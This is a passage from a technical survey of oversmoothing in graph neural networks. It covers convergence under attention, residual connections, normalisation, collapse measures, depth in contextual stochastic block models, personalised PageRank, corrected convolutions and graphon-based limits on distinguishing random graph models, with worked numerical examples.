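- If every weight is replaced by its absolute value, the products of the weight matrices stay below a fixed limit at all depths.
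- The activation function never changes a number's sign or increases its absolute value. The ReLU and most common alternatives qualify.

The limits on the weights and the activation keep the embeddings, and therefore the attention scores, bounded. The softmax of bounded scores cannot come arbitrarily close to zero, so there is some ε > 0 such that every edge has weight at least ε in every layer.

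Now choose T large enough that a T-step walk joins every pair of nodes. Every entry of a product of T successive matrices is then at least δ = ε^T. Take one feature and ignore the nonlinearity for the moment. After T layers, each node's value is an average that gives weight at least δ to the highest earlier value and at least δ to the lowest. The gap between the highest and lowest values is therefore at most 1 − 2δ times what it was. This works even if all the matrices differ. (Wu and colleagues use a more refined notion of distance to prove the same convergence.)

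Such a guarantee can be very weak. On the three-node path, if every attention weight is at least 0.1, then T = 2 and δ = 0.01, so the gap is guaranteed to shrink by only 2% every two layers. Up to 27% of it could remain after 128 layers. With uniform averaging, the difference between a and c would have halved 128 times.

To handle the nonlinearity, Wu and colleagues write the activation as multiplication by a number between 0 and 1, which can differ for each node, feature and layer. Their proof of exponential convergence for the ReLU also requires that, at regular intervals, there is a layer in which every feature is negative at some node before the ReLU is applied. By one of their lemmas, these repeated reductions drive the matrix products to zero. Under this condition, the nodes' embeddings become identical in the limit because they all go to zero.

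They also describe a two-node system with bounded weights that never converges, to show that some further restriction is necessary. (The printed version swaps the two activation matrices.) However, the system halves a value at one node and leaves an equal value at the other unchanged, which no fixed activation function can do. The example therefore shows a limit of this method of proof more than of actual networks.

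Wu and colleagues trained 128-layer networks on six datasets. The distance of the embeddings from their mean fell exponentially, but more slowly with attention than in GCNs built on P. This difference is consistent with the theory but doesn't follow from it, because the theory gives only an upper bound on how slowly attention networks converge. Wu and colleagues also didn't adjust the distance for the size of the embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the embeddings became more alike or just shrank towards zero.

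### Residual connections

With a residual connection, a layer computes H + αPHW. Oono and Suzuki point out that the corresponding lazy walk still converges, so residual connections might not help. But they also cite a report that 56-layer graph networks with residual connections performed well.

The results of Chen and colleagues help explain the discrepancy. In a linear network with α = 1 and the same weight w for every feature and layer, a residual layer multiplies an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ_r by 1 + wλ_r. The eigenvalues on the three-node path are 1, 1/2 and −1/6. If w = 1, the factors are 2, 3/2 and 5/6, so relative to the constant part, the difference between a and c is multiplied by 3/4 per layer, instead of by 1/2 as it is without the residual connection. This is equivalent to a lazy walk, which delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

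If w = −1, the factors are 0, 1/2 and 7/6. The constant part vanishes and the pattern (3, −4, 3) grows and comes to dominate the embeddings, so the layers increase the differences between neighbours. Node b becomes easy to tell from the other two, but a and c still converge because they have the same value in this pattern.

Some designs add the original input at every layer instead:

H_new = (1 − α)SHW′ + αXW″.

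In *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2024) study this layer without a nonlinearity and with random Gaussian weights. They prove that, with high probability, the embeddings stay a fixed distance away from collapse onto any single pattern that the input did not already have. With identity weights, the layer is the PageRank propagation covered in the next section. On the three-node path with P in place of S and α = 0.1, an initial difference of 1 between a and c settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.5) ≈ 0.18. However, if all nodes start with the same features, adding those features back cannot help.

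### Normalisation and noise

Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's mean over the nodes and rescales the feature to a fixed length. When a network averages with P, subtracting the mean removes the constant part, which would otherwise dominate, and rescaling keeps the rest from vanishing. Scholkemper and colleagues prove for linear networks that with k features the embeddings converge to combinations of the k leading eigenvectors of the averaging matrix. The embeddings can therefore keep up to k patterns, where an ordinary GCN keeps one, but the graph still determines those patterns.

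Subtracting the mean can also do harm. Under S, the dominant pattern is √d(i), which is constant only if all degrees are equal. When degrees differ, subtracting the mean mixes different eigenvectors, and Scholkemper and colleagues show that this can make useful information harder to extract. They propose a normalisation layer that learns what to subtract.

Injected noise gives the most general guarantee against collapse, though perhaps the least useful one. Suppose a network adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each of the p coordinates of every embedding after every layer. Haghir Chehreghani (2026) proves in *Finite-Time Node Separation in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Persistent Gaussian Perturbations* that each addition of noise increases the expected squared distance between any two nodes' embeddings by exactly 2τ²p. With τ = 0.1 and p = 32, the expected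 squared distance after each layer is therefore at least 0.64, on any graph and at any depth.

But this separation would be guaranteed even if the network replaced every embedding with zero before adding the noise. It contains no information about a node's features or its place in the graph, so a classifier cannot use it. Haghir Chehreghani's earlier paper proves a similar lower limit on the average difference between neighbours in the long run, and it explicitly does not address predictive accuracy.

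### How to measure collapse

The noise example shows that distance between embeddings is not the same as useful information, but most work on oversmoothing still relies on some kind of distance. A common choice is the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between the embeddings at the two ends of each edge. On a connected graph, it is zero only if all nodes have the same embedding. A degree-normalised version first divides each embedding by √d(i), so it is zero when the embeddings are in M.

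The choice between the plain and degree-normalised energies has to match the network. On the three-node path, the limit of the feature (1, 0, 0) under S has a degree-normalised energy of zero but a plain energy of about 0.008, although the network has lost everything except the degrees. *Position* (2026) accordingly uses the degree-normalised energy for GCNs and the plain energy for GraphSAGE and a later version of the GAT.

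In *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, Bison and Sperduti (2025) criticise a 2025 paper by Arroyo and colleagues for using the plain energy to attribute oversmoothing to layers that shrink their inputs. They argue that the plain energy is mismatched with networks that average with S. On a graph with unequal degrees, it can tend to zero in such a network only if the embeddings themselves do, which they call over-shrinking. In one test, they applied S 50 times, without weights, to a 37-node graph. The degree-normalised energy fell towards zero while the overall size of the embeddings settled near 10, so smoothing can happen without shrinking. Because the test had no weights, it does not show which of the two does more damage in networks that have them.

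Roth (2025), in the thesis *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, likewise traces conflicting definitions of oversmoothing to vanishing embeddings. Roth treats oversmoothing as a special case of rank collapse. In rank collapse, all features come to follow a single pattern across the nodes, which need not be constant. The residual network with w = −1 undergoes rank collapse without a constant limit.

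Zhang and colleagues propose measuring rank directly. Their numerical rank is the sum of the squared singular values of the embedding matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 if all features are multiples of one pattern across the nodes, and multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change it. In all three rows of the ten-layer table above, it is about 1.000001. In the example where large weights kept the nodes apart, it is 2 at every depth. Zhang and colleagues also use an effective rank, which is based on how evenly the singular values are spread.

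They tested these measures on GCNs and GATs with 2 to 24 layers, training each depth separately on seven datasets. On Cora, the 24-layer GCN was only 27% as accurate as the two-layer one. The average correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the measure was 0.91 for effective rank (after subtracting 1) and −0.72 for degree-normalised Dirichlet energy. The energy thus tended to rise as accuracy fell, as one would expect if growth in the embeddings' magnitude masked a loss of variety in their directions.

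Low rank need not mean lost information, though. If every node in one class has the embedding (1, 1) and every node in the other has (−1, −1), the rank is 1 and classification is perfect. Zhang and colleagues' proofs that the numerical rank tends to 1 are also narrower than their experiments, covering only linear networks with random weights and certain networks whose embeddings never become negative. In *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy*, Guan and Shi (2025) extend Dirichlet energy to higher-order differences between nodes and report that attention networks oversmooth by these measures too.

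Accuracy and most measures of collapse both change with depth, so they can be correlated even if neither affects the other. In *Aggregation Dispersion*, Ed-dib and Aboussalah (2026) provide a useful check with a measure that is computed from the random walk and needs no trained network. It averages the squared distance between the distributions of k-step lazy walks from every pair of nodes. They prove that this average never increases with k and eventually decays at a rate set by the spectral gap.

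Across 11 datasets and 14 model configurations, the mean absolute correlation with accuracy was 0.72 for the walk measure and 0.69 for effective rank, a difference that was not statistically significant. Absolute correlations can also overstate how well a measure tracks accuracy, because they ignore whether it moves in the right direction. On the more practical task of detecting drops in accuracy, the walk measure scored 0.60, depth alone 0.78 and effective rank 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy peaked at two layers for most combinations of dataset and model, and using any of the measures to choose the depth did no better than always using two layers.

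## How many layers help on a graph with two communities

The convergence of node embeddings explains why very deep GCNs fail, but not why two layers usually beat none. Some averaging helps because node features are noisy. For example, the words in a paper are an unreliable sign of its subject, and averaging them with the words of linked papers cancels some of the noise. Averaging also does harm, because some of the linked papers are about other subjects. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) works out both effects layer by layer in a simple random model.

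### The contextual stochastic block model

A stochastic block model is a random graph whose nodes belong to groups, with edge probabilities that depend only on the groups. The contextual version, or CSBM, adds node features. In its simplest form, N nodes fall into two equal groups. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they are in the same group and q otherwise, independently of all other pairs, so the average degree is d = N(p + q)/2. Each node has one normally distributed feature, with mean μ₁ in one group and μ₂ in the other, and standard deviation σ in both. The task is to tell a node's group from its feature after k layers.

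Wu and colleagues assume that p is larger than q and that the network is linear, so k layers compute P^k x. The result at each node still follows a normal distribution. The best cutoff lies halfway between the two group means, and it misclassifies a share 1 − Φ(z) of the nodes. Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, and

z = (gap between the group means) / (2 × standard deviation of the noise).

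A z-score of 0 means an error rate of 50%, while 1 means 16% and 2 means 2.3%. With m independent, equally informative features, the z-score is √m times as large at every depth, so the best depth stays the same. Wu and colleagues also prove that applying a ReLU after the averaging can't lower the error rate.

### Mixing and denoising

Averaging with nodes from the other group pulls the group means together, which Wu and colleagues call the mixing effect. On average, a share p/(p + q) of a node's neighbours are in its own group and q/(p + q) are in the other. One layer therefore changes the mean of group 1 to (pμ₁ + qμ₂)/(p + q) and the mean of group 2 to (pμ₂ + qμ₁)/(p + q). Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap shrinks by the factor

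g = (p − q)/(p + q)

at each layer, and by g^k after k layers. This calculation gives every node exactly the expected mix of neighbours. On an actual random graph, Wu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers the gap is very likely to be within a constant times 1/√(N(p + q)) of this value.

The useful effect is denoising. After k layers, the value at node i is Σ_j P^k(i, j) x(j), so the variance of its noise is

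σ² Σ_j P^k(i, j)².

If a k-step walk from i is equally likely to end at any of m nodes, the sum of the squared endpoint probabilities is 1/m. Any uneven distribution over the same m nodes gives a larger sum. The noise therefore depends on how widely the walk has spread. About d^k nodes lie k steps away, so the variance falls by a factor of about d per layer until the walk has covered the graph. The variance cannot fall below σ²/N. In the limit of many layers, it is σ² Σ_i π(i)², which equals σ²/N only if all nodes have the same degree.

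While the walk is still spreading, each layer multiplies the gap by g and the standard deviation by about 1/√d, so it multiplies the z-score by about g√d, which is √κ for κ = g²d. A first layer of plain averaging therefore helps if κ is above 1 and hurts if it is below. Once the walk has covered the graph, the standard deviation stops falling, and each further layer multiplies the z-score by g, which is less than 1.

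### The turning point

The best number of layers is thus roughly the number of steps a walk needs to reach the whole graph. On these random graphs, the largest distance between two nodes is about log N / log(Np). Wu and colleagues assume that p and q are large compared with (log N)/N, which makes the graph connected and the average degree larger than log N. The largest distance, and so the best number of layers, is then O(log N / log log N).

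The ratio log N / log log N grows very slowly. For a million nodes, it is about 5 with natural logarithms, or 8 with base-10 logarithms, the figure Wu and colleagues give. The theory does not determine the constant factor, so it explains why the best depth is small but cannot be used to tell whether it is two or six. Wu and colleagues' sharper bounds on the noise apply only when the number of layers stays fixed as N grows. On the sparsest graphs they allow, the turning point grows with N, so the argument there relies on a looser bound.

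### Ten thousand nodes worked by hand

Let N = 10,000, p = 0.015 and q = 0.005. A typical node has 75 neighbours in its own group and 25 in the other, so d = 100, g = 1/2 and κ = 25.

The noise is easy to approximate if all degrees are treated as equal. In that case P^k(i, j) = P^k(j, i), and the sum of squares becomes Σ_j P^k(i, j) P^k(j, i), the chance that a walk from i is back at i after 2k steps. Averaged over the nodes, this return probability is about

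(1 + 4^(−k))/N + C_k/d^k, with C_k = 1, 2, 5, 14 for k = 1 to 4.

Each eigenvalue λ of P contributes λ^(2k)/N. The first term comes from the eigenvalues 1 and 1/2, and the second from all the others, which are between about −2/√d and 2/√d. The C_k are the Catalan numbers, which count the patterns of outward and backward steps that return a walk on a tree to its start.

Suppose the group means are 0.2σ apart, which makes the initial z-score 0.1. The approximate results are:

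| Layers | Gap multiplied by | Noise (standard deviation) multiplied by | z-score multiplied by | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.101 | 5.0 | 31% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.0175 | 14.3 | 8% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.0103 | 12.1 | 11% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.0100 | 6.2 | 27% |
| 7 | 1/128 | 0.0100 | 0.8 | 47% |

Two layers are best, which fits the rough rule because d² = N. The third layer still removes about 40% of the remaining noise, but it halves the gap. After seven layers, the result is slightly worse than with no averaging.

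On sparser graphs, layers help less and the best number of layers is higher. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with N = 2,000, p = 0.0114 and q = 0.0038, which gives the same g but an average degree of only about 15. Under the same approximation, one, two, three and four layers multiply the z-score by 1.9, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.3, so three layers are best.

### What training adds to the loss

On synthetic graphs with 2,000 nodes, Wu and colleagues found that their bounds accurately predicted the best depth, which increased as the communities became stronger. They also measured both effects on three citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. As they added layers, the class means moved closer together and the variance within each class fell, levelling off after a few layers.

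The same experiments show that deep networks also fail for reasons other than averaging. In a linear network with one feature, the weight in each layer is a single number that rescales signal and noise equally, so it cannot affect the z-score. Yet accuracy fell below that of no averaging at a smaller depth in networks with trained weights in each layer than in networks that only averaged and then trained a final classifier. On synthetic data, widening the layers gradually closed this gap. On the citation networks, both kinds of network performed equally well when shallow, but beyond ten layers the kind with trained weights in each layer performed much worse, and extra width no longer made up for it.

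Much of the drop in trained networks therefore comes from the difficulty of optimising them. The exact share is hard to determine because Wu and colleagues capped the training time. Some of their configurations needed more than 200,000 iterations before validation accuracy began to rise.

### When the features leave something out

Averaging can also recover information that a node's own features lack. *Not too little, not too much* (Keriven, 2022) models each node as having a hidden position in space, on which its label depends. Nearby nodes have stronger links, and the observed features show the position only along certain directions.

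Suppose the positions form an elongated cloud in the plane, with variance 2 along the long axis and 1/2 along the short one. The label is the position along the long axis, but the observed feature mixes both axes equally. Keriven shows that on a large graph, one round of averaging multiplies the coordinate along an axis of variance v by about v/(1 + v). This factor is 2/3 for the long axis and 1/3 for the short one, so the irrelevant part of the feature shrinks faster. If the regression has no penalty on large coefficients, the unexplained share of the label's variance falls from 1/5 to 1/17 after one round and to about 1/65 after two. With a penalty, the error eventually rises again because the features become too small to use.

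If the label follows an axis with variance 1/2 and the other axis has variance 1, the useful part shrinks faster instead. The unexplained share rises from 2/3 to 9/11 after one round, and no amount of averaging helps. Linked nodes can then have very different labels, which makes this a simple example of a graph with misleading links.

Keriven proves a similar result for two groups that are far apart in the hidden space. One round moves each node about halfway towards the centre of its own group, while the centres barely move. In both settings, the rigorous part covers only the first round and shows that one round is better than none. Since infinitely many rounds are worse than none, some finite depth of at least one must be best. For classification there is no formula for that depth, and the number of nodes the proofs require grows exponentially with the dimension of the hidden space.

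### Restarting the walk

One remedy for mixing is to keep sending the walk back to its starting node. PageRank ranks web pages by how often a long random walk visits them. Personalised PageRank adds a probability α of jumping back to a chosen node at each step, so the scores continue to depend on that node.

Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, turned this into a network called PPNP. An ordinary neural network first makes a prediction for each node from its own features alone. If H holds these predictions, PPNP then computes

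Z = α (I − (1 − α)S)^(-1) H = α Σ_k (1 − α)^k S^k H,

where the sum starts at k = 0. With P in place of S, the result at node i is the expected prediction at the end of a walk that stops with probability α before each step. For α = 0.1, such a walk takes nine steps on average. Computing the inverse is expensive on large graphs, so a cheaper version, APPNP, starts from Z = H and repeats

Z_new = (1 − α)SZ + αH

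a set number of times. This is the layer from the previous section that adds the original input each time, but without weights.

On the two-group model, the restart limits both the shrinking of the gap and the reduction in noise. As on the three-node path, the gap settles at α/(1 − (1 − α)g) times its original size, again about 0.18 in the example with α = 0.1. The walk ends at its starting node with probability at least α, so the noise variance cannot fall below α²σ². In the example, the standard deviation of the noise stays near 0.1σ, about the same as after one plain layer. The z-score ends up 1.8 times its original value, compared with 14.3 times for two plain layers, and no other α raises it above 1.9 times.

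Wu and colleagues conclude from their bounds that, on large or dense graphs, the loss of denoising outweighs the benefit of reduced mixing. Their experiments with α = 0.1 support this. APPNP's accuracy fell less than plain averaging's as they added layers, but its best accuracy was lower on larger graphs and on graphs with strong communities.

On real data, APPNP did better than a carefully tuned GCN. Klicpera and colleagues ran each model 100 times with different data splits and starting weights:

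| Data | GCN accuracy | APPNP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Cora-ML | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| PubMed | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Academic | 92.1% | 93.3% |

This need not contradict the theory. These graphs have only about 3.5 to 9 links per node, so a plain layer removes much less noise than in the example, and a restart loses less of that noise reduction. The comparison also changes more than the restart, because APPNP separates the learned part of the network from the averaging. A cleaner test varied the number of steps within APPNP. Without restarts, accuracy collapsed as the steps increased, whereas with α = 0.1 it rose and levelled off at around ten steps. Values of α between 0.05 and 0.2 usually worked best. Klicpera and colleagues also trained the neural network without the graph and added the averaging only when making predictions. On most datasets this lowered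 accuracy only a little, as one would expect if the averaging mainly removes noise.

There is also a theoretical case for weights that decline geometrically with the number of steps. *Block Models and Personalized PageRank* (Kloumann, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2016) considers how to find the rest of a community from one known member. It scores each node by a weighted sum of the chances that a walk from the known member is at that node after one step, two steps and so on. On a dense graph with two equal groups, the average chances for the two groups differ by an amount proportional to g^k after k steps. Using these differences as weights gives personalised PageRank with a restart probability of 1 − g. Stronger communities therefore call for longer walks, although a remark in the paper mistakenly says the opposite.

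In the example, the formula gives a restart probability of 1/2, well above the range that worked for Klicpera and colleagues. The two problems are different, and the formula uses only group averages, not the noise around them. Kloumann and colleagues found that weights that also account for the variances and correlations of the chances performed much better than PageRank.

### Subtracting the stationary component

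The noise in the example stops falling because of the term 1/N, which comes from the eigenvalue 1. This term is the noise in the average over the whole graph, which every node shares in a deep network. Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions*, remove the component responsible before averaging. For P, this means using P − Π, where every row of Π is the stationary distribution π. The leading eigenvector of the corrected matrix then separates the two groups.

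Dropping the term 1/N from the approximate calculation changes the outcome completely. The z-score is multiplied by:

| Layers | Plain averaging | Restart with α = 0.1 | Corrected averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 2.5 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 85.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 99.7 |
| limit | 0 | 1.8 | 100 |

The last column is too optimistic, because it ignores the chance differences between nodes' neighbourhoods, which matter once the feature noise has almost gone.

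Since (P − Π)^k = P^k − Π, the corrected output differs from the plain one by the same constant at every node. A final classifier trained on the same graph could subtract that constant by moving its cutoff, so in exact arithmetic the correction adds no information. The z-score doesn't reflect this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the earlier analysis treats each node separately and ignores correlations between nodes. In practice, the cutoff would have to become more precise as the gap shrinks. Under S, the stationary component at node i is proportional to √d(i), so the correction removes something that a single cutoff can't.

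Wang and colleagues prove that corrected averaging improves up to a point and then stays there. Let D be the distance between the groups' mean feature vectors. For the matrix A/d with its constant component removed, they show that if the average degree is at least of order (log N)² and κ is large enough, some linear classifier very probably misclassifies at most a share of the order of

ρ + ρ^k (σ²/D²) log N, where ρ is a constant divided by κ.

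The proof treats the corrected matrix as g s sᵀ plus an error of size at most about 1/√d, where the vector s has entries 1/√N in one group and −1/√N in the other. The matrix therefore has one eigenvalue near g, and the others are at most about 1/√d. Relative to the signal, each multiplication by the matrix multiplies the noise in the other directions by about 1/(g√d), and the squared noise by about 1/κ, which produces the ρ^k term. Because the graph is random, the leading eigenvector differs from s by a squared distance of order 1/κ, and this part of the error does not depend on k. Every misclassified node adds at least 1/N to the squared distance between the rescaled output and s, so a small distance means few mistakes.

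Under stronger conditions, O(log N) corrected layers make it possible to classify *every* node correctly. Wang and colleagues proved this only for A/d. *A Spectral Theory of Normalized Corrected GNN Propagation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to S, the matrix in the standard GCN. A small total error could still be concentrated on a few nodes. The proof rules this out by counting walks, which is harder for S because each entry depends on the random degrees of two nodes. The theorem requires an average degree above a constant times (log N)^B for some B greater than 4. For 10,000 nodes, (log N)⁴ is already about 7,200, so the guarantee is mainly useful for far larger graphs.

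On synthetic graphs with 2,000 nodes, Wang and colleagues found that corrected networks stayed accurate at depths where the plain GCN did poorly. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, accuracy still fell with depth, but it levelled off much higher than without the correction. They attribute the fall to the number of classes. Separating several classes takes several eigenvectors, and repeated multiplication makes the one with the largest eigenvalue dominate. Chen and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, since the correction helped more on balanced subsets with two classes than on the full datasets.

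### When nodes have only a few neighbours

The theorems for the CSBM so far require the average degree to grow with the graph, but a paper in Cora has only about four links. *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs* (Baranwal, 2026) keeps the average degree d fixed as N grows, so the graph around a node looks like a random tree.

The classifier in this analysis adds the evidence from a node's own feature to the evidence from every node within a chosen distance, counting each node once. It scales down evidence from k steps away by about g^k, because the relationship between two nodes' groups weakens by about that factor when they are k steps apart. The classifier is not a GCN, and its weights come from the model, without training.

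The value of depth again depends on κ = g²d. A node has about d^k nodes at distance k, and on average those in its own group outnumber the others by about (gd)^k. Scaled by g^k, their total signal is of order κ^k and their noise is of order κ^(k/2). If κ is below 1, distant nodes contribute almost nothing. Baranwal proves that all layers beyond depth k together change the error rate by at most a constant times κ^((k+1)/3). If κ is above 1, the signal grows faster than the noise, and the error rate falls towards a floor of at most 16/(κ − 1). This bound is informative only when κ is above 17, which requires an average degree above 17. A share e^(−d) of the nodes, about 5% when d = 3, has no neighbours, so at any depth only their own features can classify them.

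In simulations with κ = 0.65, the error rate fell from 27.4% without the graph to 22.2% at depth two, then rose to 23.7% at depth six. The classifier keeps the node's own evidence at full weight. Plain averaging over neighbours would have raised the error rate from the first layer, because κ is below 1. The later rise occurs because nodes on the same branch of the tree carry overlapping evidence, which the classifier adds up as if it were independent. This is a different problem from oversmoothing. Belief propagation, an exact method that combines the evidence branch by branch, continued to improve with depth on the same trees.

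## Which random graph models a deep graph convolutional network cannot tell apart

The previous section was about sorting the nodes of one graph into groups. In other tasks the label belongs to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. Magner and colleagues study a simple version of this task, in which a classifier must tell from the graph embedding which of two known random models produced a graph. They prove that a sufficiently deep GCN built on P can separate the models only by their degrees. If corresponding nodes have the same share of the edges in both models, the graph embeddings approach the same vector, even if the models link their nodes in very different ways.

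Magner, Baranwal and Hero (2020) state the result as four theorems in the conference paper *The Power of Graph Convolutional Networks to Distinguish Random Graph Models*. The theorem numbers below are from that paper, and the proofs are in their longer 2019 preprint.

### Graphons and cut distance

A graphon is a symmetric function W that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a probability. In a graph with n nodes drawn from W, each node v has a uniformly random position x_v between 0 and 1, and each pair of nodes u and v is joined with probability W(x_u, x_v), independently of all other pairs. A constant graphon makes every edge equally likely. A stochastic block model is a graphon that is constant on rectangles. With two equal groups, positions below 1/2 form the first group and the rest form the second. The notation (p₁, p₂, q) gives the edge probabilities within the first group,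 within the second and between the two.

The cut distance measures how far apart two graphons are. Choose any two sets of positions, S and T, and compare how many links each graphon is expected to have between them, as a share of all n² ordered pairs of nodes. The largest discrepancy over all choices is the cut norm of the difference,

max over S, T of |∫_S ∫_T (W₀(x, y) − W₁(x, y)) dy dx|.

Positions are only labels, so the cut distance between two graphons is the smallest cut norm of their difference over all rearrangements of one graphon's positions. If this distance is small, large graphs drawn from the two models have similar proportions of triangles and every other small pattern.

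### Degree profiles

A node at position x expects to be linked to a share d_W(x) = ∫ W(x, y) dy of the other nodes. Let D(W) be the average of d_W(x) over all positions. The normalised degree profile is d_W(x)/D(W), the node's expected degree relative to the average. Two graphons are a δ-exceptional pair if some rearrangement φ of the positions gives

∫ |d_W₀(φ(x))/D(W₀) − d_W₁(x)/D(W₁)| dx ≤ δ,

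and they are δ-separated if none does. Below, δ without further comment means the smallest value that works for the pair.

Dividing by D(W) removes the overall density. Constant graphons of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a profile of 1 everywhere, so δ = 0. On a large graph from either model, the stationary distribution is close to 1/n at every node. A deep GCN built on P therefore has almost no information to distinguish a graph with 20% of all possible edges from one with 80%, although counting the edges would distinguish them. The limit under S is also insensitive to overall density, because it stays the same when all degrees double.

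### The test

Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose graphon W₀ or W₁, draw a graph with n nodes from the chosen graphon, and pass it through K layers. We average the node embeddings to get the graph embedding, then add an independent random number between −ε and ε to each entry. Given the result and both graphons, a classifier predicts which graphon was chosen.

The embedding has n entries. With identity inputs and weights, it is the distribution of a K-step walk from a random start, so a typical entry is about 1/n. The noise represents finite precision. The 1-WL test, covered in the next section, concerns whether two embeddings can differ at all, whereas Magner and colleagues ask how large the difference is.

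All four theorems assume that W₀ and W₁ are bounded below by a constant ℓ > 0 and that the network has at least D log n layers, where D is a large enough constant that depends on the models.

- Theorem 1: for a δ-exceptional pair, one can match up the nodes of the two graphs so that, with high probability, no entry of the noiseless embeddings differs by more than about δ/n. If δ = 0, the limit is n^(−3/2+γ) for any small γ > 0, and all but a vanishing share of the entries differ by only O(1/n²).
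- Theorem 2: if ε is above δ/(2n), there are random graph models converging to W₀ and W₁ in cut distance for which every classifier errs with probability at least (1 − δ/(2εn))^n. For δ = 0 the bound is exp(−C/(εn)), where C is a constant. The depth must stay well below √n.
- Theorem 3: for a δ-separated pair, a GCN with identity inputs and weights allows a classifier to name the model with probability tending to 1, provided ε is at most δ/(2n).
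- Theorem 4: there is an infinite family of block models, many of them far apart in cut distance, in which every pair has δ = 0.

Theorem 1 depends on how one matches the nodes of the two graphs. In a preliminary version, Magner and colleagues claimed the result for any matching. That cannot be right, because with identity inputs each entry of the embedding belongs to a particular node. If node 1 has a high degree in one graph and a low degree in the other, its entries differ by order 1/n even when both graphs come from the same model. The conference paper corrects the claim to say that the result holds for some matching.

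### Two pairs of block models

Models A and B each split n nodes into two equal groups. Model A has edge probabilities of 0.6 within the first group, 0.4 within the second and 0.2 between them. A node's expected degree is therefore 0.6 · n/2 + 0.2 · n/2 = 0.4n in the first group and 0.2 · n/2 + 0.4 · n/2 = 0.3n in the second. In model B, the corresponding probabilities are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and the expected degrees are the same, since 0.35n + 0.05n = 0.4n and 0.05n + 0.25n = 0.3n. Dividing by the average degree, 0.35n, gives both models a profile of 8/7 in the first group and 6/7 in the second, so δ = 0.

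These two models are one pair from the family in Theorem 4. If the groups contain shares k₁ and k₂ of the nodes, adding τ(1/k₁, k₁/k₂², −1/k₂) to the edge probabilities leaves every expected degree unchanged. For equal groups this is (2τ, 2τ, −2τ), and τ = 0.05 turns the first model into the second. With τ = −0.15, the first model becomes (0.3, 0.1, 0.5), in which nodes link mostly to the *other* group, and a deep GCN cannot tell this model from the other two either.

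Changing the first model to (0.55, 0.45, 0.2) gives expected degrees of 0.375n and 0.325n. The profile becomes 15/14 and 13/14, which differs from the earlier one by 1/14 at every position, so δ ≈ 0.0714.

One can follow the embeddings of all three models layer by layer if every degree takes its expected value. A walk from a random start begins in the first group with probability 1/2. Under (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), that probability tends to 4/7, and each step multiplies the remaining difference by 5/12, the second eigenvalue of the walk between groups. Under (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) the limit is also 4/7, but the eigenvalue is 17/24. With identity inputs and weights, the entry for a node in the first group is therefore 1/n times

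8/7 − (1/7)(5/12)^k or 8/7 − (1/7)(17/24)^k.

The difference from the (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) model, in multiples of 1/n, is:

| Layers | (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), δ = 0 | (0.55, 0.45, 0.2), δ = 0.0714 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.069 |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.071 |

One layer separates the two models in each pair about equally well. Further layers increase the difference for the second pair, up to δ, but erase it for the first pair after the second layer. Magner and colleagues emphasise that whether depth helps or hurts depends on the pair of models.

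The two models that a deep GCN confuses differ more in cut distance and triangle count than the two it separates. The cut distance is 0.025 between the confused models, (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), and at most 0.0125 between the separated models, (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.45, 0.2). A graph with 1,000 nodes has about 8.3 million triangles under (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and about 10.4 million under (0.7, 0.5, 0.1). Under (0.55, 0.45, 0.2) it has only about 6% fewer than under (0.6, 0.4, 0.2).

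### Why the embeddings converge

The proof of Theorem 1 starts with the case of identity inputs and weights and no nonlinearity. It compares the K-step walk on each graph with that graph's stationary distribution, then compares the two stationary distributions.

In a dense random graph, a node at position x has degree n d_W(x), with a relative error of order 1/√n. Stationary probabilities are proportional to degrees, so the node's stationary probability is close to d_W(x)/(n D(W)), its normalised degree divided by n. If the two graphs have close profiles, nodes at corresponding positions therefore have close stationary probabilities. When δ = 0, these probabilities differ only by random errors of order n^(−3/2).

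The theorem has a slip when δ is positive, because δ is the *average* difference between profiles and the theorem bounds the *largest* one. Suppose every node has the same expected degree in one model, while in the other model 5% of nodes have twice the average expected degree and the rest have 18/19 of it. Then δ = 0.1, but the entries for the high-degree nodes differ by about 1/n, ten times the stated limit. The slip doesn't affect the two block-model pairs, because the profiles in each pair differ by the same amount at every node.

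The next step shows that the walk mixes in O(log n) steps. Magner and colleagues use the bottleneck ratio, which is the smallest value of

(number of edges leaving S) / (sum of the degrees in S)

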